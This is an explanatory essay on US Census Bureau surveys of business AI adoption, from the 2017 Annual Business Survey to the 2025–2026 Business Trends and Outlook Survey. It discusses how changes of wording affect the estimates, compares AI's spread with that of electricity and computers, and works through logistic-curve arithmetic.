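# What Nikolas Zolas's Census findings on AI adoption imply for forecasts of AI's spread and economic impact

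## What Zolas and his coauthors found about early AI use

Nikolas Zolas is an economist at the US Census Bureau's Center for Economic Studies. With coauthors inside and outside the Bureau, he produced the first large, representative measurements of how many American firms use artificial intelligence. Their best-known result is that about 6% of firms used it in 2017, with very large firms far more likely to use it than small ones. Forecasters of AI's economic impact will want this figure because it looks like the first point on an adoption curve, but it is less clear whether a count of firms using AI can show how fast AI will change the economy.

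Economists use the word diffusion for the spread of a technology among its possible users and its deepening use within each of them. An adoption rate, the share of firms that report any use of the technology, measures only the spread. Measuring the deepening requires data on intensity, meaning how much of a firm's production, functions or working time involves the technology. Diffusion matters most for a general-purpose technology such as electricity, which firms use across the economy, which keeps improving and which prompts further inventions. Some forecasters use the term "AI takeoff" for a rapid acceleration in what AI systems can do, and others use it for a rapid acceleration of economic growth. AI capabilities could accelerate inside a few laboratories while hardly any other firms used AI, so a survey of firms is mainly evidence about economic growth. The Census papers contain no forecast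 of either kind of takeoff.

### The 2018 survey

The data come from the Annual Business Survey (ABS), which the Census Bureau runs with the statistical arm of the National Science Foundation. In June 2018 the Bureau mailed it to about 850,000 firms with employees, across all private nonfarm sectors, and asked mainly about calendar year 2017. The law requires firms to respond, and about 583,000 (near 69%) did. The Bureau matched 573,000 of them to its administrative records. Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, used those records to reweight the answers by firm size, age and industry to represent the whole population of employers. Other surveys of the time found much higher rates of AI use (42% of enterprises in a European Commission survey), but they overrepresented larger companies.

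A short technology module asked firms how much of their information was digital, which computing functions they bought as cloud services, and how far they used a list of advanced technologies in producing goods or services. For each technology a respondent could tick no use, testing, use in less than 5% of production or service, 5% to 25%, more than 25%, or "don't know". Zolas and his coauthors counted five items on the list as AI:

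- machine learning (2.9% of firms used it)
- voice recognition software (2.5%)
- machine vision, the automatic analysis of images (1.8%)
- natural language processing, the handling of human speech or text by computer (1.3%)
- automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around a site without a driver (0.8%)

A firm counted as an AI user if it used any of the five technologies at all. The list predates generative AI, which produces text, images or code and came into wide use after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

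### Why the headline is 6.6%, 5.8% or 4.5%

Zolas and colleagues give two adoption rates for AI, 6.6% with estimates for firms that did not answer and 4.5% without them. About 45,000 firms skipped the technology module. Another 40,000 to 105,000, depending on the item, ticked "don't know", possibly because the person filling in the form was often a financial analyst who did not know what technology the rest of the firm used. To estimate the missing answers, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the firms that had answered, relating use of each technology to a firm's size, industry, age, average pay, state and answers on digital records and cloud services. They then assigned each firm that had not answered the probability of use that the model predicted.

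Zolas also coauthored a later paper on the same survey, *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reports a third figure, 5.8%. It is based only on the 447,000 firms whose answers on AI were reasonably complete, with no missing answers filled in. The 5.8% and the 4.5% appear to be the same number of AI users divided by different totals. After weighting, the 447,000 firms represent about 4.05 million firms, and the full matched sample represents 5.18 million. Roughly 235,000 firms would be 5.8% of the first total and 4.5% of the second. If so, the 4.5% counts every firm that did not answer as a non-user and is too low.

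For most purposes, 5.8% is the best of the three figures. The 6.6% figure relies on a model that is poor at identifying AI users. When the researchers tested it on firms whose answers they already knew, it did well mainly because nearly every firm is a non-user, and its accuracy dropped sharply when they excluded the non-users. The 5.8% figure may still be slightly low, because large firms are the most likely to use AI, and firms with 250 or more workers were over twice as common among those that skipped the module as in the whole sample.

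### Size, sector and intensity

The share of firms using or testing AI rises through all twelve size classes that Zolas and colleagues chart, from 5.3% in the smallest to 62.5% among firms with 10,000 or more workers. Part of the rise occurs because a large firm has more places where somebody might be using AI, and one use anywhere makes the whole firm a user. If a firm of 1,000 people were simply a hundred ten-person businesses, each with a 5.8% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one of them did would be over 99%. McElheran and colleagues point out that, by this reasoning, large firms ought to have even higher rates than they do. A "yes" from a giant firm is therefore much weaker evidence of how the typical person there works than a "yes" from a firm of ten.

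Only 2.2% of all firms used AI in more than a quarter of their production or service, but between 25% and 30% of the largest firms did. A firm's age mattered less than its size. When McElheran and her coauthors compared firms of similar size in the same industry and state, the oldest were one or two percentage points less likely to use AI than the young ones, although the raw figures for large firms show higher adoption among older firms.

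Manufacturing and the information sector had the highest rates of AI use, at about 12% of firms each. The rate was roughly 4% in construction and retail trade, and below 6% in finance, insurance and real estate, even though firms there had digitized heavily. Among narrower industries outside manufacturing, the highest rates were, surprisingly, in medical and diagnostic laboratories (24%) and physicians' offices (19%), ahead of software publishers (16%). Voice recognition accounts for most of the medical lead, since 20% of the laboratories and 16% of the physicians' offices used it. Much of what the survey counted as AI in 2017 was therefore a fairly narrow tool.

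The manufacturing figure may be too high. Machine learning was most common in metalworking machinery manufacturing and in machine shops, at about 12% of firms in each, ahead of software publishers at about 10%. Zolas and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have misread the word "machine", though they also acknowledge that manufacturers were by then buying equipment with built-in learning algorithms. Misreading is plausible because the module had gone through only one round of trial interviews, when the Bureau normally requires two, and firms did misread another item. They took "automated storage and retrieval", which was meant to describe warehouse machinery, to mean data storage, and the researchers had to discard those answers. The researchers could not also discard the machine learning answers because they make up too much of the AI total.

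### Counting workers instead of firms

Most American firms are tiny, so the share of firms using AI is a poor guide to the share of workers at those firms. The second share, called the employment-weighted rate, counts all workers whose employers report some use of AI. In an invented economy of 1,000 firms, 995 have 10 workers each and five have 600 each, for 12,950 workers in all. If 55 of the small firms and three of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 58 in 1,000, or 5.8%. Those 58 firms have 2,350 workers (550 in the small ones and 1,800 in the large ones), so the employment-weighted rate is about 18%. McElheran and colleagues found nearly the same rates in the real data, where 5.8% of firms used AI and those firms employed 18.2% of workers.

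The higher figure is easy to misuse because it counts everyone employed by an AI-using firm, including people who never work with AI. If each of the three large firms in the example used AI in a single department of 60 people, and everyone in the 55 small firms worked with it, only 730 workers would have any contact with AI. They would make up 5.6% of the workforce, slightly less than the adoption rate for firms. Zolas and his coauthors treat their own employment-weighted figures as an upper bound on workers' exposure because a firm may use a technology at only some of its sites.

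### Digital records, cloud services and trials

Firms that used AI had usually adopted simpler technologies as well. With missing answers filled in, 90.2% of firms that collected any of the listed kinds of business information kept some of it in digital form, and 78.4% of firms with any computing function bought at least one cloud service. Only 6.6% of all firms used AI. Zolas and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which most cloud customers had digital records and firms with advanced technologies almost always bought cloud services. They attribute this to machine learning's need for plenty of data and the computing power to process it, which also helps to explain why small firms, with little data, saw little return. McElheran and her coauthors compared firms of similar size and age in the same industry and state. They found that firms that bought cloud services were five percentage points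 more likely to use AI, and firms with digital information were two points more likely.

Cloud services appear nearly necessary for AI use but far from sufficient. In the next wave of the survey, *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that 86% of AI-using firms also used cloud computing, while only 8% of cloud-using firms used AI. A forecaster might infer from this hierarchy that the slower spread of the underlying technologies limits how fast AI can spread. That inference fits machine learning that a firm trains on its own records much better than it fits an AI product that arrives already trained. A survey of one year also cannot show that firms adopted the underlying technologies first.

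The survey also separated firms that were testing a technology from those using it. A technology early in its diffusion should have many testers for each user. In the 2017 data, most of the listed technologies had fewer than 30 testers per 100 users. Machine learning had about 24, and augmented reality had the most, at nearly 50. McElheran and colleagues report that 5.8% of firms were using at least one of the five AI technologies, and another 1.1% were testing but not yet using any. They treated testing as a leading indicator and inferred that AI use was "not poised to change dramatically".

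The share of firms testing AI, 1.1%, is the closest thing to a forecast in the Census papers, but it is weak evidence that adoption would stay nearly flat. If every tester had become a user, the adoption rate would have risen to only 6.9%. But the growth this implies per year depends on how long trials last. If 1.1% of firms are in a trial at any time and all the trials succeed, year-long trials add 1.1 points a year to the adoption rate, while three-month trials add 4.4. The survey did not record how long trials lasted, and it could not capture firms that would start using AI without a trial or the effect of products not yet released. Later Census surveys have recorded much higher use, though with different questions.

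### Why most firms did not use AI

The 2019 ABS went to more than 300,000 firms and covered 2016 to 2018. It replaced the list of AI technologies with one general definition of artificial intelligence. Under that definition, Acemoglu and colleagues, again including Zolas, found that 3.2% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 12.6% of workers.

The drop from 5.8% to 3.2% almost certainly reflects a change in the questionnaire rather than firms abandoning AI. The new form defined AI in terms of "making machines intelligent" and listed specialized software as a separate item. A clinic with voice recognition could easily have ticked the software box and left the AI box empty. The share of robot-using firms that reported AI also fell, from 57.5% in the first wave to 30% in the second. Acemoglu and his coauthors call the two adoption rates close and note the differences in definitions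 and periods. Those differences matter more for anyone fitting a growth curve to the two points, because the change of questionnaire shifted the estimate by nearly half.

The 2019 form also included a question about what had held firms back, and the answers may be the most useful evidence on later diffusion. Of the firms not using AI, 49% said the technology was not applicable to their business, and 41% said nothing had adversely affected adoption. Only 7% called AI too expensive and 2% called it immature, while about 1% each cited a lack of data, skills or capital. Complaints were more common among firms that used AI, with 17% finding it too expensive and 10% finding it immature. Fewer than a fifth of even these firms described their use as high.

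Judging by these answers, lower prices alone would have persuaded few non-users to adopt AI. Many might have adopted it if it could have done more of their work, and they could name few other obstacles in advance. Managers can also misjudge whether a technology applies to their business, especially one they have never tried, so the 49% partly reflects what people knew about AI in 2018.

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which production consists of many separate tasks. A firm can automate a task by paying a fixed cost, which it can recover only if the technology suits the task and the firm is large enough or pays high enough wages. Under this model, adoption would be low and concentrated in big firms. They say these automation technologies are not general-purpose, because each application needs its own customized equipment or algorithm.

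They also found that firms using any of the five technologies in the 2019 module (AI, robotics, dedicated equipment, specialized software and cloud computing) had 11.4% higher labor productivity than comparable firms. Most adopters reported no change in their number of employees. The productivity gap is a correlation across all five technologies, so it cannot show what AI alone contributed. Adopters were already paying higher wages in 2015, before the period the survey covered.

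### How the authors read the low rate

McElheran and colleagues put more weight on how widely AI was used. They take no position on whether AI is a general-purpose technology, but they list signs that it could become one: firms in every sector used it, its use clustered with that of cloud computing and robotics, and firms that had recently changed their production or delivery processes were more likely to have it. Zolas coauthored both papers, and their views can be reconciled. A general-purpose technology can start as a set of narrow tools, each expensive to fit to its task, but such tools can also stay narrow, and data from 2017 cannot show which will happen with AI.

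McElheran and her coauthors think AI use fell short of the "hype" probably because of frictions in putting it to work, such as the need to redesign business processes around it. Large firms had overcome these frictions far more often than small ones. So had some of the startups most likely to grow: 19% of those with venture capital funding used AI, against 6% of those without it. If such firms expand, AI's share of the economy will grow even if no other firms adopt it. If the advantages of scale reinforce themselves, an "AI divide" could open between firms and between cities. For these reasons, they write that early use could "foreshadow economic and social impacts far beyond this limited initial diffusion". They give no date or growth rate for these impacts, and they concede that their findings fall short of "sharp predictions".

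## Why later estimates of AI use are higher

A later Census survey reported lower AI use, but it differs from the earlier one in ways that make a real fall very unlikely. In September 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, 3.7% of firms in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) reported using AI, compared with 5.8% for 2017 in the earlier survey. The BTOS goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, drawn from a rotating sample of 1.2 million. Zolas did not write the main papers on it. One of them, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), covers the survey's first six months and describes how it differs from the earlier one.

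The list of technologies is probably the biggest difference. The 2018 ABS never used the term AI, and some of the voice recognition software and guided vehicles that firms reported may not have contained any. The BTOS named AI and asked whether the firm had used it "in producing goods or services". A similar change of wording had already lowered the measured rate between two waves of the ABS. The ABS also asked mainly about a whole year, while the BTOS asks about two weeks, so a firm that used AI only for one spring marketing campaign could easily count as a user in the ABS but not in the BTOS.

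The 5.8% leaves out firms that answered "do not know", while the BTOS rates in effect count them as non-users. This explains only a little of the gap. Leaving them out raises the BTOS rate for February 2024 from 5.4% to 6.0%, and a similar adjustment would raise the first BTOS rate from 3.7% to about 4.1%. The samples also differ, since most firms answered the mandatory ABS but only about 16% answered the BTOS.

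Bonney and her coauthors treat the 2019 ABS as the closest match because it also asked about AI by name. With "do not know" answers removed from both surveys, they find that adoption nearly doubled, from 3.2% in 2016–2018 to 6.0% in February 2024. But the employment-weighted rate fell from 12.6% in the ABS to an average of 9.4% in the first months of the BTOS. Small firms might have taken up generative AI quickly, as the paper suggests, but the fall in the weighted rate would suggest that large firms were giving AI up, which is much harder to believe. The Census figures for 2017 and 2023 therefore cannot be joined into a trend, and a growth rate calculated from 5.8% in 2017 to any BTOS figure has no clear meaning.

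### Growth on one wording

The Bureau kept the same BTOS question for two years, so the increase over that period is the best evidence of real growth. The adoption rate was 3.7% in September 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024. By September 2025 it had reached 10%, according to Nathan Goldschlag, who coauthored the 2024 paper and was writing for the think tank Economic Innovation Group.

Growth was uneven. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, found that the adoption rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. That implies a rate of about 5.7% in September 2024, hardly changed from February of that year. In the first six months of the survey, about one in seven firms using AI did not expect to be using it six months later.

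### The new question in November 2025

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question from whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions", and the measured adoption rate jumped seven points to 17.3%. At the previous year's pace, two months of growth would have added about 0.7 points, so nearly all of the jump came from the new wording.

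The Bureau made the change after interviewing respondents. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents did not think of their business as producing goods or services and assumed the question did not apply. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, had argued for nearly a year that the official figure was too low. Ramp also reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because it would leave the Bureau unable to track growth since 2023.

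Multiplying the old figures by about 1.7 would not give a reliable continuous series, because the effect of the new wording varied by sector. Allen's figures show that it raised the reported rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, perhaps because many manufacturers used AI in the office and had correctly said that they did not use it in production. The right factor may also have changed over time. Still, the new question is better for most purposes, since so much work takes place outside production.

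Reported AI use has kept rising under the new wording, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of Census data compiled by a health care AI consultant. The table matches the one national figure in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% for the survey that closed on May 3.

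AI use among firms with 250 or more workers averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The latest single reading was probably a little higher, because the rate was rising. AI use rose later among small firms. The Census Bureau found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 workers between December 2025 and May 2026. Under 20% of firms with one to four workers used AI in that period, but their six-survey average was 23.3% by October.

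An executive order then led to another rewording. Since October 19, 2026, the form has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with new examples and a note that the term used to be artificial intelligence. Kent Applied's table shows 24.2% for the first survey with this wording, down 0.4 points from the previous survey, and 25.0% for the second, which covers the two weeks to November 1. The initial dip is well within the survey's normal variation (the rate fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 with no change of wording). The new name seems to have made little difference so far, though two surveys are too few to detect a small effect.

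### How far AI reaches inside firms

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau added detailed questions on AI to the BTOS. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyze the answers in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and put the adoption rate at 18%, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50% and 60% used AI. About 117,000 businesses responded, near 10% of those the Bureau contacted, a lower response rate than in the survey's first months. The Bureau weights the answers by state, sector and size, but this cannot correct the estimates if AI users are more or less willing to respond than similar firms.

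Among firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed on the form. Sales and marketing was the most common (52% of users), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common, which helps explain why the old question missed so much AI use.

The Bureau also asked what workers did with AI. Staff used it for work tasks in 23% of firms, which employed 41% of workers. That is five points more than the share of firms that reported using AI in a business function, so at least 5% of firms had workers using AI but reported none in any function. The true share must be higher, because some firms reported AI in a function but no use by workers. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported its use for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information and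 47% for analyzing documents. Two thirds of firms said AI only supplemented what workers did.

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*, using the same data, that 64% of adopters changed nothing about the business in order to use AI. About 15% had trained staff, another 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. In the equivalent survey two years earlier, only 50.5% had changed nothing and 20.8% had trained staff. The share that changed nothing could rise without early users becoming less committed, because many more firms were using AI by the later survey, and its broader question also counted firms that used AI only for things like drafting emails. A forecaster who treats each new adopter as equal to the earlier ones will probably overestimate how much the economy has changed.

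### Why surveys from late 2025 range from 18% to 78%

Other surveys from the same months reported far higher figures. Allen compares the BTOS with the Real-Time Population Survey, whose respondents are individuals, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, whose respondents are senior executives. The table also includes the employment-weighted BTOS rate and a measure that Ramp calculates from its customers' payments.

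| Survey or index | Who or what supplies the data | What it counts | Late 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Whoever completes the firm's form | Firms using AI in any function | 18% | Allen |
| BTOS, employment-weighted | Whoever completes the firm's form | Workers employed by those firms | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% | Allen |
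| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers employed by firms using large language models | 54% | Allen |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers employed by firms using any AI | 78% | Allen |
| Ramp AI Index | Payment records | Ramp customers paying for AI | 46.6% | Ramp |

Some of these gaps arise because the figures measure different things. The 54% should be below the 78% because large language models are only one kind of AI. The 41% should be below the 54% because a firm that uses language models usually has some staff who do not.

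The gap between 18% and 78% is harder to explain. Allen thinks the main reason is that the BTOS counts each firm equally, and most are tiny, while the executive survey weights firms by employment. Firms with 250 or more workers are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. That explanation now looks incomplete, because weighting the BTOS by employment raises its rate only from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points. The other 46 must come mostly from whom each survey reached, what it asked and who answered.

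Allen discusses several possible explanations. Executives may know more about AI use across the company than the person who completes a Census form, and they may feel pressure to say that the firm uses it. BTOS respondents who remember the old question may still report only substantial uses. Allen gives little weight to "do not know" answers, which came from about 10% or 11% of BTOS respondents. These answers matter more in the employment-weighted rate because the firms that give them tend to be larger, averaging 49 workers in 2023–24, compared with 34 for AI users and 19 for non-users.

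The surveys of firms and workers also conflict, which suggests that firms underreport. The BTOS found that 41% of workers were at firms where anybody used AI for work tasks, while the Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI themselves. If both were right, nearly everyone at the firms with any AI use would have to be a user. The survey of individuals also covers government employees and the self-employed, whom the BTOS leaves out, but they are too few to explain the conflict unless their use is extraordinarily high. More likely, many people who fill in the firm's form do not know whether their colleagues use AI.

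Even the figure reported by workers is a weak measure of how much they use AI. Only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week. In the executive survey, the most common answer for time spent using AI was up to an hour a week.

Ramp's index records whether a business paid for an AI product, so it doesn't depend on what survey respondents know. It stood at 46.6% in December 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the index had passed half of "all businesses", but the data series it links to cover only "Ramp Businesses", meaning Ramp's own customers. Firms that choose a newer software platform to manage their spending are probably quicker to buy other software too. Within that group, the index may be too low because it misses free tools and AI features built into other products. It is useful for tracking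 which AI companies are gaining business customers, but it cannot replace a representative survey.

### Testing two short-term forecasts

Few firms were testing AI in 2017, and McElheran and her coauthors took this as a sign that AI use would not change dramatically. The low estimates of AI use in 2023 suggest that they were right for several years. But the testing rates could not have predicted the rise that followed, because firms in 2017 could not test chatbots that went on sale five years later.

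Firms' own plans are a more direct guide. The BTOS also asks whether a business expects to be using AI in six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (the agency that compiles US GDP), Highfill and Samuels compared these plans with later use. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and then close to expectations. According to TechInformed's account of the paper, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

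The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* says that predictions came within two percentage points of actual use on average, with large differences between industries. But a forecast of no change would also have come within two points on average, because the national rate under the old wording rose by about 6.3 points in two years, or 1.6 points per half-year. The change of question also complicates comparisons. If plans that firms reported in mid-2025 under the old wording were compared with use measured under the new wording, use would appear to have grown much faster than firms expected.

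Goldschlag makes a better case for using firms' plans, arguing that they predicted a turning point. In August 2024 the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb while actual use stayed on its earlier path, and about six months later actual use began to rise faster. Since then firms have again underestimated their future use. Between December 2025 and May 2026, no more than 23% expected to be using AI within six months, but 24.6% were using it by early October.

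Firms seem much worse at predicting how they will use AI. In early 2024, 42% of those planning to use it expected to train staff and 38% expected to develop new workflows. Two years later, only about 15% of users had done either, although the broader question explains part of the shortfall. Highfill and Samuels also compared firms' reasons for adopting AI, as reported in the 2019 ABS, with what later happened in their industries. Productivity grew somewhat faster in industries where expanding the range of products was a relatively strong motive. Where firms wanted to automate labor, labor's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Highfill and Samuels call the links murky, and industry averages are too coarse to show whether the adopters got what they wanted.

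### The slowdown of autumn 2025

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of BTOS data and said in its title that AI adoption was trending down at large companies. In Willison's reconstruction, the rate for firms with 250 or more workers peaked at around 14% that July and then fell to about 12%. In November, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and concluded that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy". It described the 11% as the share of Americans using AI at work, which an employment-weighted rate does not measure. In the Real-Time Population Survey that month, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs.

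The fall among large firms was small for a survey of this size. Each late-2025 survey had roughly 440 responses from firms with 250 or more workers, about 2% of some 20,000 in total. A rate of 12% from 440 firms has a margin of error of about three points. Pooling six surveys reduces it to a little over one point, so a two-point dip could be real. Allen also finds that growth slowed in most of the large industries around the second quarter of 2025. But a few months of data were not enough to tell a pause from the start of a decline, and the question did not capture most office uses of AI.

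The Census Bureau changed the question before it was clear whether the dip would last. Under the new wording, the six-survey average of AI use among large firms rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October.

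## How AI's spread compares with electricity, computers and the internet

AI has spread faster than most technologies in history, according to *After the ChatGPT Moment*, in which the research institute Epoch AI compares AI's spread with American households' adoption of technologies from electricity to the internet. But a household with electricity had paid for wiring and a regular supply, while a person who uses AI may only have typed a few questions into a free chatbot. A fair comparison needs the same unit (firms, workers, households or machine power), the same threshold of use, and comparable starting dates.

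Manufacturing shows how much the threshold matters. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 23% of plants used some AI in 2021, based on a mandatory Census survey of about 28,500 plants. Allen's figures imply that in 2025 only about 5% of manufacturing firms reported using AI under the old BTOS wording and 12% under the new one. The drop probably again comes from differences between the surveys, since the 2021 survey reached many large plants and listed specific technologies.

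Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) make the best-matched comparison in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They modeled their question about generative AI on one the government first asked workers about computers in 1984. That year, three years after the IBM PC's release, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% used generative AI for theirs. The published version of the paper has higher estimates and concludes that AI spread faster at work than the PC did.

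AI's lead is larger when home use is included. Nearly 40% of adults had used generative AI by August 2024, while the internet had reached 20% after two years and the PC 20% after three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (St. Louis Fed, 2025) reports that generative AI's share was 54.6% by 2025.

Even the matched question doesn't show the difference in how much workers used each technology. Many early computer users were secretaries, who probably used their computers for much of the day. Bick and his coauthors estimate that workers spent only 1% to 5% of all working hours using generative AI in late 2024.

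### When AI's clock starts

The three economists counted years from each technology's first mass-market product. Other starting dates for AI are possible, and they change the result. The table below compares the 41% of workers who used generative AI in November 2025 with the share who used computers the same number of years after the IBM PC's release. The computer figures for years 8 and 13 assume steady growth from 25% in 1984 to 50% in 1997.

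| Start of AI's clock | Years to November 2025 | Workers using generative AI | Workers using computers at the same age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 13 | 41% | 44% |
| 2017 | 8 | 41% | 34% |
| Late 2022 | 3 | 41% | 25% |

AI's spread therefore looks slightly slower than the computer's, somewhat faster or much faster, depending on the starting dates. The case for counting AI from 2012 is that a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin that year, and firms began to use the technique soon afterward. But 2012 marks a technical breakthrough, while the PC's spread is counted from the arrival of a product. If the computer is also counted from a breakthrough, the first microprocessor in 1971, then its adoption after 13 years, in 1984, was only 25%, and AI is again well ahead.

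The main reason to choose 2017 is that Zolas and his coauthors measured AI use that year, when 5.8% of firms already used it. Late 2022 is the best choice for generative AI. In a 2024 paper cited by Allen, Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas found a sudden jump in the formation of AI-related businesses in 2023, which gives that choice some support. Late 2022 suits the BTOS less well because the survey also counts older kinds of AI, such as machine learning.

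### Electricity and the redesign of factories

Electricity is the usual example of slow diffusion. Goldschlag notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. By another measure he cites, electricity supplied 9% of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 and 53% in 1929. Both series end around 1929, but the second is lower, probably because it excludes power that factories generated themselves.

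In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts his observation that in 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery.

David mainly argued that productivity depended on how factories used their motors. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central engine through heavy overhead shafts. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which barely raised productivity. The gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, an arrangement called unit drive. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's argument, factories could then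 be lighter, single-story buildings with machines arranged in the order materials moved. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the resulting acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, more than three decades after the first factory motors.

By this account, the 64% of AI-using firms that changed nothing about their business to use AI resemble the factories that replaced the engine but kept the shafts. But electricity is only one case, and the timing has varied among general-purpose technologies, so forty years is a poor default for AI. Productivity gains came faster from computing than from steam, according to the IMF (2025). Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found in *General Purpose Technologies* that electrification spread more broadly than information technology and that the productivity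 slowdown was stronger in the computer era.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 47 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, an update covering 31 technologies and 139 countries, puts the average at 41 years and also finds that lags have declined.

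These lags measure how late a technology arrives in a country, not how long it then takes to spread through the economy. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* charts phone calls relative to economic output, and the lines for countries such as the United States, Japan and Malawi look like the same curve shifted sideways and up or down. The sideways shift is the adoption lag, and the vertical shift is the difference in intensity of use.

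For chatbots, the sideways shift (the delay in adoption) is close to zero in most countries, because anyone with an internet connection could try one soon after release. The vertical shift (the gap in how much countries use the technology) may not shrink in the same way. In *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) found that poor countries' adoption lags had moved closer to those of rich countries over two centuries, but the gap in how much they used the technologies had widened.

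### Working through an S-curve

To turn adoption rates into a speed, forecasters usually fit a logistic S-curve, which has the formula

share of firms = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the slope, t is the date and m is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. If every firm will eventually adopt, K is 100%. The odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) then grow by the same factor every year, and r is the natural logarithm of that factor.

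Tabarrok reports that AI adoption, measured with the old BTOS wording, rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The odds of adoption grew by a factor of 2.9, from 0.038 to 0.111, so the log-odds rose by 0.53 a year. Going from 10% to 90% adoption means multiplying the odds by 81, which would take 8.3 years at that rate.

In Kent Applied's table, AI use under the new wording rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% on October 4, 2026, 322 days later. The odds rose from 0.209 to 0.326, a log-odds slope of 0.50 per year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% would take 8.7 years. Calculating each slope within a single wording avoids counting the jump between wordings as growth.

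The table compares Goldschlag's historical examples with Allen's figures for workers' use of generative AI, using the same formula and an assumed ceiling of 100% throughout.

| Technology | Unit | Change | Slope per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers at work | Employed adults | 25% to 50%, 1984–1997 | 0.09 |
| Electricity in factories | Horsepower | 9% to 53%, 1909–1929 | 0.12 |
| Generative AI at work | Workers | 31% to 41%, 2024–2025 | 0.42 |
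| AI, new BTOS wording | Firms | 17.3% to 24.6%, 2025–2026 | 0.50 |
| Social media | Adults | 5% to 40%, 2005–2010 | 0.51 |
| AI, old BTOS wording | Firms | 3.7% to 10%, 2023–2025 | 0.53 |

AI is spreading at about four times the speed of factory electricity and at nearly the same speed as social media. This fits Goldschlag's conclusion that AI looks remarkably fast beside physical technologies and less unusual beside digital ones. However, the units differ, and the slope for computers is probably too low because many jobs in the 1990s had no use for one, so the estimate should assume a lower ceiling on adoption, which would make the slope steeper.

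In 2021, 12% of American manufacturing plants used robots, about half the share that used some AI. The first industrial robot had gone to work sixty years earlier. The large plants in the AI survey may account for part of the gap.

The choice of ceiling matters even more for projections. The two data points from the new wording imply an adoption rate of about 63% by early 2030 if all firms eventually adopt AI, but 45% if only half ever do. Both curves fit the data exactly, and even in October 2027 they would be only two percentage points apart, at 35% and 33%. A gap that small is hard to tell from the BTOS's normal variation, so another year of data might not settle which ceiling is right.

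The slope also varies with the period measured. From November 2025 to early May 2026 it was 0.32, at which rate going from 10% to 90% would take almost 14 years. From May to October it was 0.71, which would shorten that to about six years. These calculations illustrate the method and are not a forecast.

A logistic curve also describes only the share of firms that use AI at all. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies no longer fits this curve once the measure includes intensity of use. One reason is that a share cannot exceed 100%, while the amount of electricity or computing each firm uses has no such limit.

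### Why depth lags breadth

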